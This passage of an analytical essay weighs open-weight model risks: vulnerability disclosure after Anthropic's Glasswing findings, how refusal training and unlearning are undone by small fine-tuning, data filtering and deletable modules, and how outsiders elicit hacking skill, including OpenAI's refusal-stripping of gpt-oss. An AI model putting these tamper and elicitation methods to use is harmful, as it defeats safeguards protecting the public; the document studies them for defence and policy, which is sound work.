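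VulnCheck prefers to compare the 202 fixes with Anthropic's total of 26,153 findings, which gives 0.8 per cent. That is a little unfair to the maintainers, because about nine in ten findings hadn't reached them. Of the flaws that Anthropic had reported and not withdrawn, about 9 per cent had a confirmed fix. Neither figure is evidence that the extra discoveries are quickly leading to protection.

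Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complains that almost nothing has been patched, that something about the data seems "fishy", and that Anthropic won't release the details. It also rejects the common belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details, since information about an unpatched flaw would help attackers. But it also has a commercial interest in the model's reputation, which is hard to test without them.

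Some software was fixed quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. In three weeks, business customers of another Anthropic product used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes this to businesses fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who also have to handle outsiders' reports. Firefox is open-source too, but Mozilla has a security team. So the delay in other open-source projects seems to come from a shortage of people to write fixes, which money could partly solve, rather than from the difficulty of the flaws.

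The Firefox result also weakens the earlier evidence that stocks of flaws are shrinking. Shi and colleagues had found Firefox getting safer over nine years, but Mozilla found 271 flaws with Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with an older model two versions earlier. Some of the 271 may be new or minor. But a falling rate of discovery seems to mean partly that people have used up the flaws their current tools can find. A better tool then raises the rate again, so an estimate like OpenBSD's 67.6 per cent depends on how people were searching at the time.

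Models like this change both sides of Rescorla's inequality. If many people run similar models over the same code, they will probably find many of the same flaws, as Ozment expected of people with similar tools, so *p* rises and keeping a flaw secret becomes more dangerous. Anthropic expects many companies to soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. But the models also make it quicker and cheaper to turn a known flaw into an attack, so *C*pub rises too, unless operators install patches faster.

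### Fixing a flaw before announcing it

Ideally, the patch is ready, and if possible installed, before attackers learn about the flaw. Responsible disclosure helps by giving the software's maker time to work on a patch before the flaw becomes public. Under the convention Anthropic follows, that happens 90 days after discovery or about 45 days after the patch, whichever comes first. When Ozment was writing, CERT/CC, which coordinates such reports, gave makers 45 days.

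A deadline for publishing a flaw keeps software makers from putting off the fix. Arora and colleagues, whose research Ozment summarises, found that publishing a flaw immediately led makers to patch faster and more often, but also increased attacks. In their model, neither immediate publication nor permanent silence was best. Other researchers concluded that when several makers share a flaw, no disclosure policy can guarantee that all of them will release a patch.

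Flaws in Linux's core software usually seem to be patched by the time they are publicly disclosed. *The Scrutiny Gradient* (2026), an unreviewed draft, lists 1,051 such flaws with recorded fix and disclosure dates, of which 77.6 per cent were fixed on or before the day of disclosure.

An open-source project can't really keep a fix private, because anyone can read the changed lines. An attacker who sees a new length check learns where one was missing. Rescorla noted this in 2004. He thought the maker of a closed program might be able to hide a fix inside a routine update, though he had heard rumours that attackers were already taking updates apart to find what had changed. Attackers could now ask an AI model to take updates apart for them.

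Calling a fix routine also hides it from the people who need it, as happened in the nine weeks between Ollama's fix and its public entry. According to *The Scrutiny Gradient*, only 5.6 per cent of 23,122 changes to Linux code that looked relevant to security ever received a number in the public catalogue. Many of the others may not have mattered much, but where one did, an operator following the catalogue would have had no reason to install it quickly, while an attacker reading the changes could have noticed it.

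Glasswing starts earlier, by giving chosen makers the means to find their own flaws. Their customers get patches before most attackers have a comparable model, and nobody has to announce anything until the patches are widely installed. Those customers include a great many people, since the partners build much of the software on which the internet runs. But a maker outside the group, or a volunteer with a queue of 40 reports, gets much less out of the arrangement, and a private company decides who is in it. (Whether open-weight models would give the others a better chance is a separate question.)

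### What an installed patch does

Software flaws often don't get fixed for everyone, so critics of open weights shouldn't rest their case on the idea that they do. A maker can take two years to fix a flaw, a maintainer may have no time to fix it, and an operator may never hear about the patch. No one in this debate has shown that reporting a typical flaw reduces the total number of break-ins, although the later studies make this more plausible than Rescorla thought.

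The total harm does not show who is harmed. Suppose a researcher reports a flaw in a program that two hospitals use, and one installs the patch the same day while the other waits a year. Attackers can use the announcement against the slow hospital, perhaps for the whole year, but not against the quick one. If the researcher had kept quiet and an attacker had found the flaw, both hospitals would have been open to attack, and the quick one could have done nothing about it. Reporting lets operators protect themselves, and each one that installs the patch leaves attackers with one fewer target. Once the slow hospital installs it, the attack stops working there too.

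The 2026 backlog is therefore a serious but ordinary problem. Most maintainers with thousands of unresolved reports want to fix the flaws, and most people who run their software would welcome the fixes. More staff, better reports and automatic updates would all help, and late fixes are still useful. None of this helps with an attacker's copy of a model that can break into networks, because the attacker doesn't want it fixed.

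## Can a capability be taken out of a released model?

If Z.ai came to regret that GLM-5.3 can break into networks, it would have to make a version of the model without that skill and then persuade people to switch to it. This would make outsiders much safer only if the people who attack networks switched too.

The browser's maker can write its fix in an afternoon by adding a length check. Researchers have spent years trying to remove skills from finished models, but the skills have repeatedly returned.

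### Skills that come back

Developers usually start with safety fine-tuning. They train the finished model further on harmful requests paired with refusals, until it also refuses similar requests that weren't in the examples. But the knowledge needed to answer those requests stays in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's capabilities, and that a little more fine-tuning can revive those capabilities.

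*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews several experiments that removed or weakened a model's refusals. In one, about a hundred examples were enough to remove them. In another, fine-tuning a model weakened its refusals even though the data was harmless.

Developers have since tried to make refusals sturdier. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defences, against nine kinds of tampering. The researchers tried 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack, as a determined attacker might. They counted an attack only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test, because some attacks produce a model that complies with every request but is too damaged to be much help. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how compliant, specific and convincing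 they were. For every model, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74.

Defences tend to look better in the papers that introduce them than in independent tests. In a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, Casper and colleagues noted that inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. Independent testers found that the best defences resist several hundred steps.

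Unlearning is more ambitious because it aims to remove the knowledge itself. The developer collects a "forget set" of material on the unwanted subject and a "retain set" of material the model should still handle well, then adjusts the weights so that the model gets worse on the forget set and stays the same on the retain set. One method, MaxEnt, trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about the next word in the forget set. Another, circuit breaking, scrambles the internal signals that unwanted material produces.

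A model trained to forget a subject can do very badly on it until someone fine-tunes the model. In one test of the unlearning method *BLADE* (2026), an AI judge scored the model's remaining knowledge at 0.01, compared with about 0.6 to 1.8 for seven competing methods. Fine-tuning the model with one pass through the forget set, the data it was meant to forget, then removed much of the benefit, as it did for the closest competitor.

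That test is a little harsh, because the attacker has the missing material and the model may just be learning it again. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a fairer one. For example, after a developer makes a model unlearn 200 facts, testers fine-tune it on 100 of them and ask about the other 100. If the facts were gone, the model should still do badly on those it wasn't retaught. Deeb and Roger tested leading methods this way and found recovery rates above 88 per cent.

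*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an experiment by Łucki and colleagues on a model that had unlearned hazardous knowledge. Fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of that knowledge. Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model a hazardous subject, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Łucki and colleagues concluded that unlearning was not meaningfully more robust than safety fine-tuning, and that both mostly hide knowledge without removing it.

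Researchers can partly explain why so little further training restores an unlearned skill. One standard method leaves the weights at a point where the model does badly on the forget set but improves sharply if the weights move slightly, as they do in almost any further training. Researchers are trying to find points where small movements make less difference, which may help against small amounts of fine-tuning. But for now, a developer that unlearns a skill can't be confident that the skill is gone rather than hidden, even in its own copy of the model.

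### Leaving the material out

If knowledge is hard to remove from a model, a developer could keep it out by filtering the pretraining data. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns from an enormous collection of text. Filtering removes hazardous documents from that collection beforehand.

O'Brien and colleagues ran the most thorough public test of filtering for this purpose. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), aiming for models that knew little about biological weapons. As a harmless stand-in for that knowledge, they used a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts had written about neighbouring topics in biology.

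Their filter began with a list of key terms that an AI model extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. A program flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. In the stricter version, the researchers removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, they used a small classifier to check the flagged documents for the final phase of training and put back the harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training did, so this filtering would be practical for a developer.

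The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. When they had to judge each possible answer to a biology question separately, they did no better than chance. They did better when they could compare the four options, and in that format circuit breaking was somewhat better at suppressing a model's knowledge. Part of the reason is that some multiple-choice questions can be guessed without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest answer in the original set would have scored 46 per cent, so the researchers had removed the questions that other models could guess from the options alone.

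To simulate an attack, they then fine-tuned the models on the documents that had supplied the key terms. The fine-tuning ran for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two Nvidia data-centre chips. The filtered models were still substantially resistant at the end, after more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't restore the biology knowledge, but it soon made circuit breaking ineffective.

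An attacker who fine-tunes an unlearned model is uncovering knowledge it still has, while a filtered model has to be taught that knowledge. But 10,000 steps isn't much teaching, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, since anyone able to run 100 steps could run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They think the main obstacle may be getting good training data. The documents and questions they used came from a project that cost over $200,000, and a collection of dangerous material would probably be harder to put together. They don't know how much effort an attacker would need to put into such a collection before it worked.

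Filtering doesn't stop a model from using material that the attacker supplies along with the question. The researchers had an AI model write 1,000 questions, each meant to be easy for a non-expert with the summary of a particular biology paper and hard otherwise. The filtered models did well when given the summary. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the summary, so the two defences complement each other. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

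O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper can also read it, so the model may not add much. This is a fair point about a small model that answers questions, but it is less reassuring for a much more capable model that can search for the papers, combine them and plan the work. Missing knowledge probably matters less as a model gets better at using what it reads.

They also tried replacing the missing facts with false ones by training models on documents that another AI model had rewritten to be wrong. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the biology questions.

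The models were also small, had no training as chatbots, and were weaker than other open models of their size. The researchers could try only the attacks they thought of, and others may work better. Filtering also seems to do little about general tendencies such as producing abusive text. The researchers guess that it works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the training documents, but not for behaviour that a model can pick up almost anywhere.

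If that is right, filtering suits biological weapons better than it suits GLM-5.3's skill at breaking into networks. That skill relies on programming and knowledge of how computer systems are set up, and both appear throughout the text that makes the model a good programming assistant. A filter could remove guides to hacking, but a model that understands software well might work out much of what they contained.

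### Compartments that a developer can delete

Filtering also leaves the developer with a single model that lacks the filtered knowledge for every user. A vaccine laboratory that needs virology would need a separate model, at the full cost of training.

Researchers have therefore tried to confine hazardous knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can remove. An early method, described in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), set aside some parameters for a subject such as biology and erased them after training. This worked better than filtering the training data when some documents were mislabeled. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues at AE Studio and Anthropic then extended the idea to several subjects at once with a method called GRAM, described in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026).

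GRAM adds a small module to each layer of the model for each hazardous subject. Training on ordinary text updates the shared parameters in the usual way. Training on virology text always updates the virology module, but updates the shared parameters only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Most of what the model learns specifically about virology therefore ends up in the virology module. Afterwards the developer can delete that module, or leave it in for a vaccine laboratory. With four subjects, one training run produces 16 possible models.

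To measure how much of a skill is left, the researchers ask how much ordinary training would have produced it:

compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to match the altered model ÷ all the training the ordinary model had.

If the ordinary model was trained for 10,000 steps, and after 6,000 it predicted virology text as well as the altered model does, the ratio is 0.6. A perfect method would score 0 on the subjects it removes and at least 1 on the rest.

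The first test used two million children's stories sorted by topic. On the topics the researchers kept, GRAM averaged 0.95 and filtering 0.96. On stories about deadlines, which they removed, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering 0.65. Even filtering left a score well above zero, probably because a model that can write stories in general can write a passable one about a deadline.

The researchers then trained an 800-million-parameter model on web pages, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. GRAM again roughly matched filtering. When they hid the labels on half the data, GRAM did much better, scoring 0.60 on the removed subjects against 0.85 for filtering, where lower is better. Filtering lets an unlabelled virology paper through to the whole model, while GRAM seems to send most of it to the virology module anyway. This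 matters in practice because nobody can correctly label all the text on the web.

Roland and colleagues also fine-tuned the reduced models to bring the removed subjects back. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, while fine-tuning mostly reversed MaxEnt's unlearning. But they used only about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues, though their models were also smaller. They call this a limited adversary and expect a more determined one to partly recover the skill even from a filtered model.

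The researchers trained the cybersecurity module on research papers and measured how well the model predicted more such papers. They didn't test whether it could carry out an attack. A model without the module might predict security papers badly and still be able to break into a network with the programming skill left in its shared parameters. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that some skills may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will. The largest model in the experiments had 5 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3.

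GRAM would still appeal to developers that publish weights, because they could delete the dangerous modules just before release and keep the complete model on their own machines for approved customers. Roland and colleagues suggest this use, and Dario Amodei called the research possibly promising for open-weight models in Anthropic's published reply to July's open letter.

### Prevention comes before release

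Filtering and GRAM prevent a capability, so they have to be in place before anyone downloads the model. If Z.ai had built GLM-5.3 with a hacking module that really contained the skill, Z.ai could quickly delete the module from its own copy, but everyone who had already downloaded the weights would still have it.

The developer also needs to know beforehand what to leave out. Both methods depend on a list of dangerous subjects, and an ability that surprises everyone after release wasn't on the list. If outsiders discover such an ability in one model, any developer can filter for it in the next. Public scrutiny can therefore improve later models, although the model already released doesn't get any safer.

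Outsiders have more trouble checking the filters themselves. When O'Brien and colleagues were writing, several leading developers had said they filtered their data, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they knew the filtering had worked. There is a reason for some secrecy, since Zingg and colleagues report evidence that an attacker who knows how a filter works can get poisoned documents past it.

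Developers can at least test the result as an attacker would. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats this as necessary for open-weight models, because users can alter them after release. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI tested versions it had deliberately fine-tuned for harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI said that even these did not reach its threshold for high capability. This is encouraging, but OpenAI was assessing its own product, and the same report lists the real-world effectiveness of such protections as a key gap in the evidence.

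### Who could retrain the model

Zingg and colleagues think that retraining from scratch is the only sure repair. If the developer won't do it, supporters of openness could say that outsiders should. Anyone may retrain an open model in principle, but they need the training data and the computing power.

Most developers don't publish their training data. In October 2026, Zingg and colleagues' list of models with open weights but closed data included DeepSeek V4, Google's Gemma 4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 family. Research groups such as Ai2 and EleutherAI publish nearly everything, and so do the makers of Apertus, a Swiss model. Zingg and colleagues count Nvidia's Nemotron 3 as fully transparent, but Nvidia left out data it had no right to redistribute.

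Outsiders can't work out the training data from a model's weights. Nobel and colleagues describe training as a kind of compression that permanently discards information, and compare the model to a cake, which nobody can take apart to find out exactly what went into it. Without the data, outsiders can adjust a model but can't rebuild it or take it in a new direction. Apple could build its operating system Darwin on other people's open-source software because it had the source code and not just the finished programs. Nobel and colleagues argue that no outsider, however skilled, could have used the weights of Llama 2 to build Llama 3.

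For the same reason, outsiders can't send a fix back to the developer the way Intel sends fixes to Linux. Even a developer that wanted such contributions would have trouble judging them.

Computing power is the other obstacle. The leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. O'Brien and colleagues show that a non-profit group and a government institute can train small models from scratch with some donated chips, but Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as those models.

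A cheaper way may be to train a new, smaller model on the old one's answers, leaving out the unwanted subject. O'Brien and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which this worked, but with models of no more than 500 million parameters. The new model would also be less capable than the one it was meant to replace, so people would have less reason to switch to it, and the correction depends on their switching.

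### Whether operators switch

Even if a corrected version exists, the developer of an open-weight model can't guarantee that anyone will adopt it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Zingg and colleagues point out that operators who run the model offline may not even hear of the update.

New models spread quickly. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found that five of the ten most downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. So a developer that built its correction into a better model could expect many people to adopt that model, including some who didn't care about the correction.

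But download figures count how often people fetch a model, and are weak evidence of when they stop using the previous one. A company that downloaded a model in 2024 and still runs it every day may add nothing to the count for 2025. The other five models on the list were either older or of a different kind, so the figure is also consistent with many people staying with old models. It is better evidence of how fast a correction could spread than of how completely it would replace the faulty version.

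Models built from other models are a particular problem. The list by Zingg and colleagues includes BgGPT, a Bulgarian model made by further training Google's Gemma 2, and a version of the Singaporean model SEA-LION that builds on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. If Google removed a dangerous skill from Gemma 4, which it has since released, the change wouldn't affect BgGPT, because BgGPT's weights are a separate file that Google doesn't control. To get the fix, the Bulgarian team would have to repeat its training on the new model.

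The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that developers who build on an open-weight model inherit its flaws. Their users may not know which model is underneath, so they may not realise that a warning about Gemma 2 applies to them. The same happens in software when a program includes someone else's faulty component, but the program's maker can often swap in the repaired one without rewriting everything else.

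An operator who does switch to the corrected version can undo the correction by accident. Suppose a hospital downloads a version trained to unlearn some hazardous chemistry, then fine-tunes it on its own patient letters. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, such harmless training can bring the unlearned material back. Compressing a model by storing its weights less precisely, which people often do to fit it on smaller machines, can have the same effect, according to *KUDA* (2026). The hospital would have no reason to test for chemistry, so it would still believe it had the safe version.

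Filtering does better here, since O'Brien and colleagues' models still lacked the filtered information after harmless fine-tuning. If a hospital switched to a filtered model and adapted it, the model would probably still lack that information. This protects outsiders a little, because strangers can't get the information from the hospital's chatbot, but the hospital put few people in danger to begin with.

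### The copies attackers keep

As critics of open release argue, people who would use a model to harm others have the least reason to switch to a newer version. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, withdrawing the old model from download sites would still hinder many casual malicious users, but not motivated ones.

Licences do little about users who keep the old version. A licence could require users to move to the corrected version, but to enforce it the developer would have to find those who didn't and have some power over them. Özcan and colleagues recount reports that people in China had allegedly used Meta's models for military purposes, which Meta's licence already forbade. Meta could object, but the weights remained available.

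Old models lose some of their value. If every new open model lacked the ability to break into networks, an attacker would have to choose between an ageing model with the skill and a more capable one without it. After a few years, the old model might work poorly against systems that defenders had improved with newer models. This may be the most realistic way for a released capability to fade, and it doesn't require attackers to cooperate.

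Leaving a skill out of models works only if every developer near the frontier does it and keeps doing it. If one company didn't, attackers would have a reason to upgrade to its model. Z.ai followed GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3, which produced the strongest result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model.

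## Does public discovery teach attackers what they would not have known?

An attacker who has kept an old model has all of its skills, but he may not know that a particular skill is there or how to bring it out. Someone who examines the model in public may tell him, though this does little harm if he would have found out anyway. For software flaws, researchers could estimate how often two people find the same thing by counting duplicate reports. Nobody collects reports of models' abilities in the same way, so researchers have to consider what attackers could work out for themselves.

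### The attackers in the middle

Shevlane and Dafoe graph how much a publication helps people depending on how capable they already are. The curve rises and then falls, because people at the low end can't apply what they read and people at the high end would probably have discovered it without help. People in between, in the "Goldilocks zone", gain the most.

One way to put numbers on the curve is to multiply the chance that an attacker can use the finding (*a*) by the chance that he would not have made it himself. If *d* is the chance that he would have,

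gain = *a* × (1 − *d*).

Suppose someone publishes a way to get a downloaded model to break into networks. To use invented numbers, a state's hacking unit could almost certainly use it (*a* = 0.95) but would very likely have worked it out anyway (*d* = 0.9), so its gain is about 0.1. For a criminal gang with two competent programmers, *a* might be 0.7 and *d* 0.2, which gives 0.56. For someone who has never programmed, *a* might be 0.05 and *d* zero, which gives 0.05. A small gain for the state could matter more than a large one for the gang if the state would do more damage with it.

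The width of the zone depends on the finding. Shevlane and Dafoe describe an "Einstein case", in which only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, so even very capable attackers learn something from it. The other extreme is the "script kiddie" case, named after amateurs who run other people's attack programs. Using the finding takes almost no skill, so the zone includes people who could never have found it.

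A dangerous capability in a downloaded model is probably closer to the script kiddie case. Irregular needed a set of simulated networks to measure what GLM-5.3 could do, but an attacker can try the model on a real one. Because the model writes and repairs its own attack scripts, he needs less skill to use what he learns than he would with a research paper.

### The announcement, the method and the modified model

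Someone who discovers such a capability can choose how much to publish. She can announce that it exists, explain how to bring it out, or upload a modified copy of the model that does it on request. Shevlane and Dafoe make a similar distinction for research. A scientific insight mostly helps skilled people who couldn't quite have reached it, code helps less skilled people who couldn't have rebuilt it from the paper, and weights help people who couldn't afford the training. Carried over to findings about a released model, the distinction looks roughly like this:

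| What she publishes | What attackers gain | What defenders gain | Attackers who gain most |
|---|---|---|---|
| An announcement that the capability exists | They learn which model to download and that the effort may pay | A warning, and a reason to hurry | Skilled people who hadn't thought to look |
| The method of bringing it out | They skip the trial and error | They can check the claim, test other models and search their own systems | People who can follow a method but not devise one |
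| A modified model, ready to use | Nearly everything except a computer to run it on | A tool for security teams that can't modify a model themselves | People without the skill, data or money to modify a model |

An announcement can give attackers almost no new information. Z.ai had already said that GLM-5.3 was good at finding and exploiting security flaws when it published the weights, so not many attackers can have learned something they had no reason to suspect from Irregular's results. They would learn more from an announcement about an ability that nobody expected.

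Publishing the modified model is the hardest to justify. Removing a model's refusals takes little work, so a competent attacker gains very little from a copy without them, though an incompetent attacker may have no other way to get one. But if someone has spent a lot of money training the model for a harmful purpose, uploading it gives everyone the result of that training.

Discoverers also can't fully control what other people do with a partial disclosure. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that a publication without practical tools often prompts others to build them. An announcement that a popular model can do something alarming will send people looking for the method, and some of them will publish it.

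### How much skill outsiders bring out

The method is more useful to an attacker if it gets much more out of the model than simply asking does. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed improvements made after a model's main training, such as better prompts, access to tools, and software that guides the model through a task. They compared these improvements by estimating how much extra training would have produced the same gain. Most matched more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

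Models' scores on some hacking tests have risen sharply after further effort. Petrov and Volkov (2025) recount in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* that Meta's researchers reported success rates of 5 per cent on one type of memory flaw and 24 per cent on another. A Google team raised these to 100 and 76 per cent with straightforward changes to the software around the model. On another test, GPT-4o went from 40 per cent to 92 per cent after five weeks of work.

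Petrov and Volkov of Palisade Research wanted to see whether a crowd would do better than one team of testers. In March 2025 they invited AI developers into two hacking contests, in which teams look for secret strings hidden in deliberately flawed programs. Using their own agent as a guide, they set the difficulty of the first contest so that AI would solve about half of the 20 challenges, but four of the seven AI agents solved 19. The best agent came 20th out of 403 registered teams, most of them human. The total prize fund was $7,500.

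The second contest was harder, with 62 challenges and more than 8,000 teams. The best AI agent solved 20 and finished in the top 10 per cent. Palisade's best entry solved only five, largely because its software wasn't built to interact with other machines over a network, which about two thirds of the challenges required. The winning AI team had spent about 500 hours on its software. If Palisade had tested only its own agents, it would have greatly underestimated what AI could do in that contest.

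This is good evidence for the finding step of the many-eyes argument but weaker evidence for releasing weights. Palisade's best entry in each contest was an off-the-shelf copy of Claude Code, which runs on Anthropic's closed models, so a crowd can improve the tools around a model without having its weights. The crowd also had gaps. Palisade invited nine start-ups that sell AI hacking tools, and none accepted. People with the best methods may have commercial reasons to keep them private, and criminals have their own reasons to do the same.

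Changes to the weights can help too. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, asked how far an attacker could improve an open-weight model with very little money and no outside knowledge. They took a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and 36 problems from a hacking contest for high-school students. It solved 58 per cent of them in a single attempt. They then tried five ways of improving it:

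- letting it try again;
- letting it take more steps in each attempt;
- having it rewrite its own instructions after a failure;
- fine-tuning it on its own successful attempts;
- having it redesign the procedure it followed.

Rewriting the instructions worked best. With eight hours on one data-centre chip, costing less than $36, it raised the result by more than 40 per cent, which would take 58 per cent to above 81. Fine-tuning on only 33 successful attempts also helped with problems the model hadn't seen.

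Some of the gain comes from counting several attempts instead of one. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding on each independent try, the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. This is a fair way to count when attackers are searching a program on their own computer, where they can restart as often as they like and tell at once whether an attack worked. It overstates the model's ability when the target is a live network that locks accounts after a few failed logins. Wei and colleagues make this distinction and recommend assessing the two situations separately.

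Outsiders can greatly increase a model's measured ability, but that doesn't show that publishing their methods greatly increases what attackers can do. The $36 improvements used only the model and feedback on whether it had succeeded. A gang with two competent programmers could find them by itself, so their *d* is high. The winning agent, which took 500 hours of work, is a better example of something attackers would want. Yet in the easier contest another entrant solved the same 19 challenges after 17 hours, so even that work may be less scarce than it sounds.

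It also matters whether outsiders are finding a skill or adding one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) uses "elicitation" for further training that makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, and "creation" for training that makes new behaviour possible. A higher score after training doesn't show which has happened. If an attacker's training creates a skill, nobody could have discovered it by testing the released model. A developer that wants to know what it is releasing therefore has to test what others could train the model to do.

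### OpenAI's attempt to look first

OpenAI tried to do this before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how they played the part of a well-funded attacker who has good engineers, can collect specialist data and can spend over a million dollars on computing, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods, which few real attackers would have.

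OpenAI first trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero without much loss of general ability. On one test of dangerous biological knowledge, the model OpenAI intended to release scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored above the human experts. Testing only the released model would therefore have measured its safeguards rather than its capability.

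For biology, the researchers then trained the model to search the web while it worked and gave it practice on specialist questions, including laboratory protocols that another model had added mistakes to. For hacking, they trained it on 264 contest challenges, giving it a command line and standard tools.

The biology training helped. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, and on that one it was a point ahead. On four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it was about level with o3 on average and three to five points ahead of a DeepSeek model that could browse the web. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help towards known threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its safety advisory group reviewed the tests and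 concluded that the altered model didn't reach High in biology or hacking.

The hacking training achieved very little. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. Several other methods, including choosing the best of many suggested actions, added no more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional challenge to reach a 75 per cent success rate. That many tries might be feasible on an attacker's own computer but would probably attract attention on somebody else's.

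This result is compatible with the large gains from $36 of computing, because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to use tools and work through long tasks. The model failed mostly because it managed time badly and gave up too early, and more hacking practice didn't fix these problems. Wei and colleagues had an easier test and a model with more room to improve. How much outsiders can improve a model after release seems to depend partly on how much the developer has already done.

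Wallace and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their training data was small and had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their supporting software was simple, and other researchers have done better with more elaborate set-ups. They also didn't give rival open models the same hostile training, so they underestimated what those models could do. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, so the error didn't favor OpenAI. A single team with a release date can't reproduce what thousands of people will try over several years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that, for some models, third parties have reportedly used better supporting software to reveal stronger hacking abilities than pre-release tests had measured.

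OpenAI released the results and a broad outline of the method but withheld the altered weights. Wallace and colleagues thought such a general outline would help attackers less than openness would help everyone else. Wei and colleagues, however, published their code. Both choices are defensible, because many attackers could use the $36 methods anyway, whereas making the biology model took a specialist team, private data and OpenAI's training system.

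### From a test score to a novice at the bench

The altered gpt-oss could answer questions about biology better than some experts. That doesn't show whether an attacker could use the answers, and the best evidence on that question comes from a laboratory study. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI tools. The other could use the internet and the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

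Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended 39 four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Massachusetts. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed the three central tasks: keeping cells alive, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus. The people who judged the results didn't know which group a participant was in.

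Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference well within what chance would produce. More people with AI succeeded at growing cells, 68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent, but that difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

The researchers then pooled the tasks in a model they chose after the main analysis, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. So AI probably helped somewhat, although it may have made no difference or even made success less likely.

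Several things kept novices from using the models' knowledge in the lab. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, and a novice couldn't recognise the errors. Two fifths of the people with AI never uploaded a photograph to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

The trial is weak evidence that AI was harmless, because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also warn against treating the result as a worst case. The models are now more than a year old, better biology tools have appeared, and people who have used AI for longer may get more out of it.

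The participants were also at the lower edge of the Goldilocks zone rather than inside it, and publication helps such people least because they can't apply what they read. A trained biologist who lacks one particular piece of knowledge might gain far more from the same model, but this trial wasn't designed to measure that. A model can also carry out more of the work in hacking than in biology. A novice who gets advice on growing cells must still keep them alive himself, whereas a novice hacker can have GLM-5.3 type the commands. The trial therefore doesn't show that published hacking methods are equally hard to use.

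### Risk compared with what

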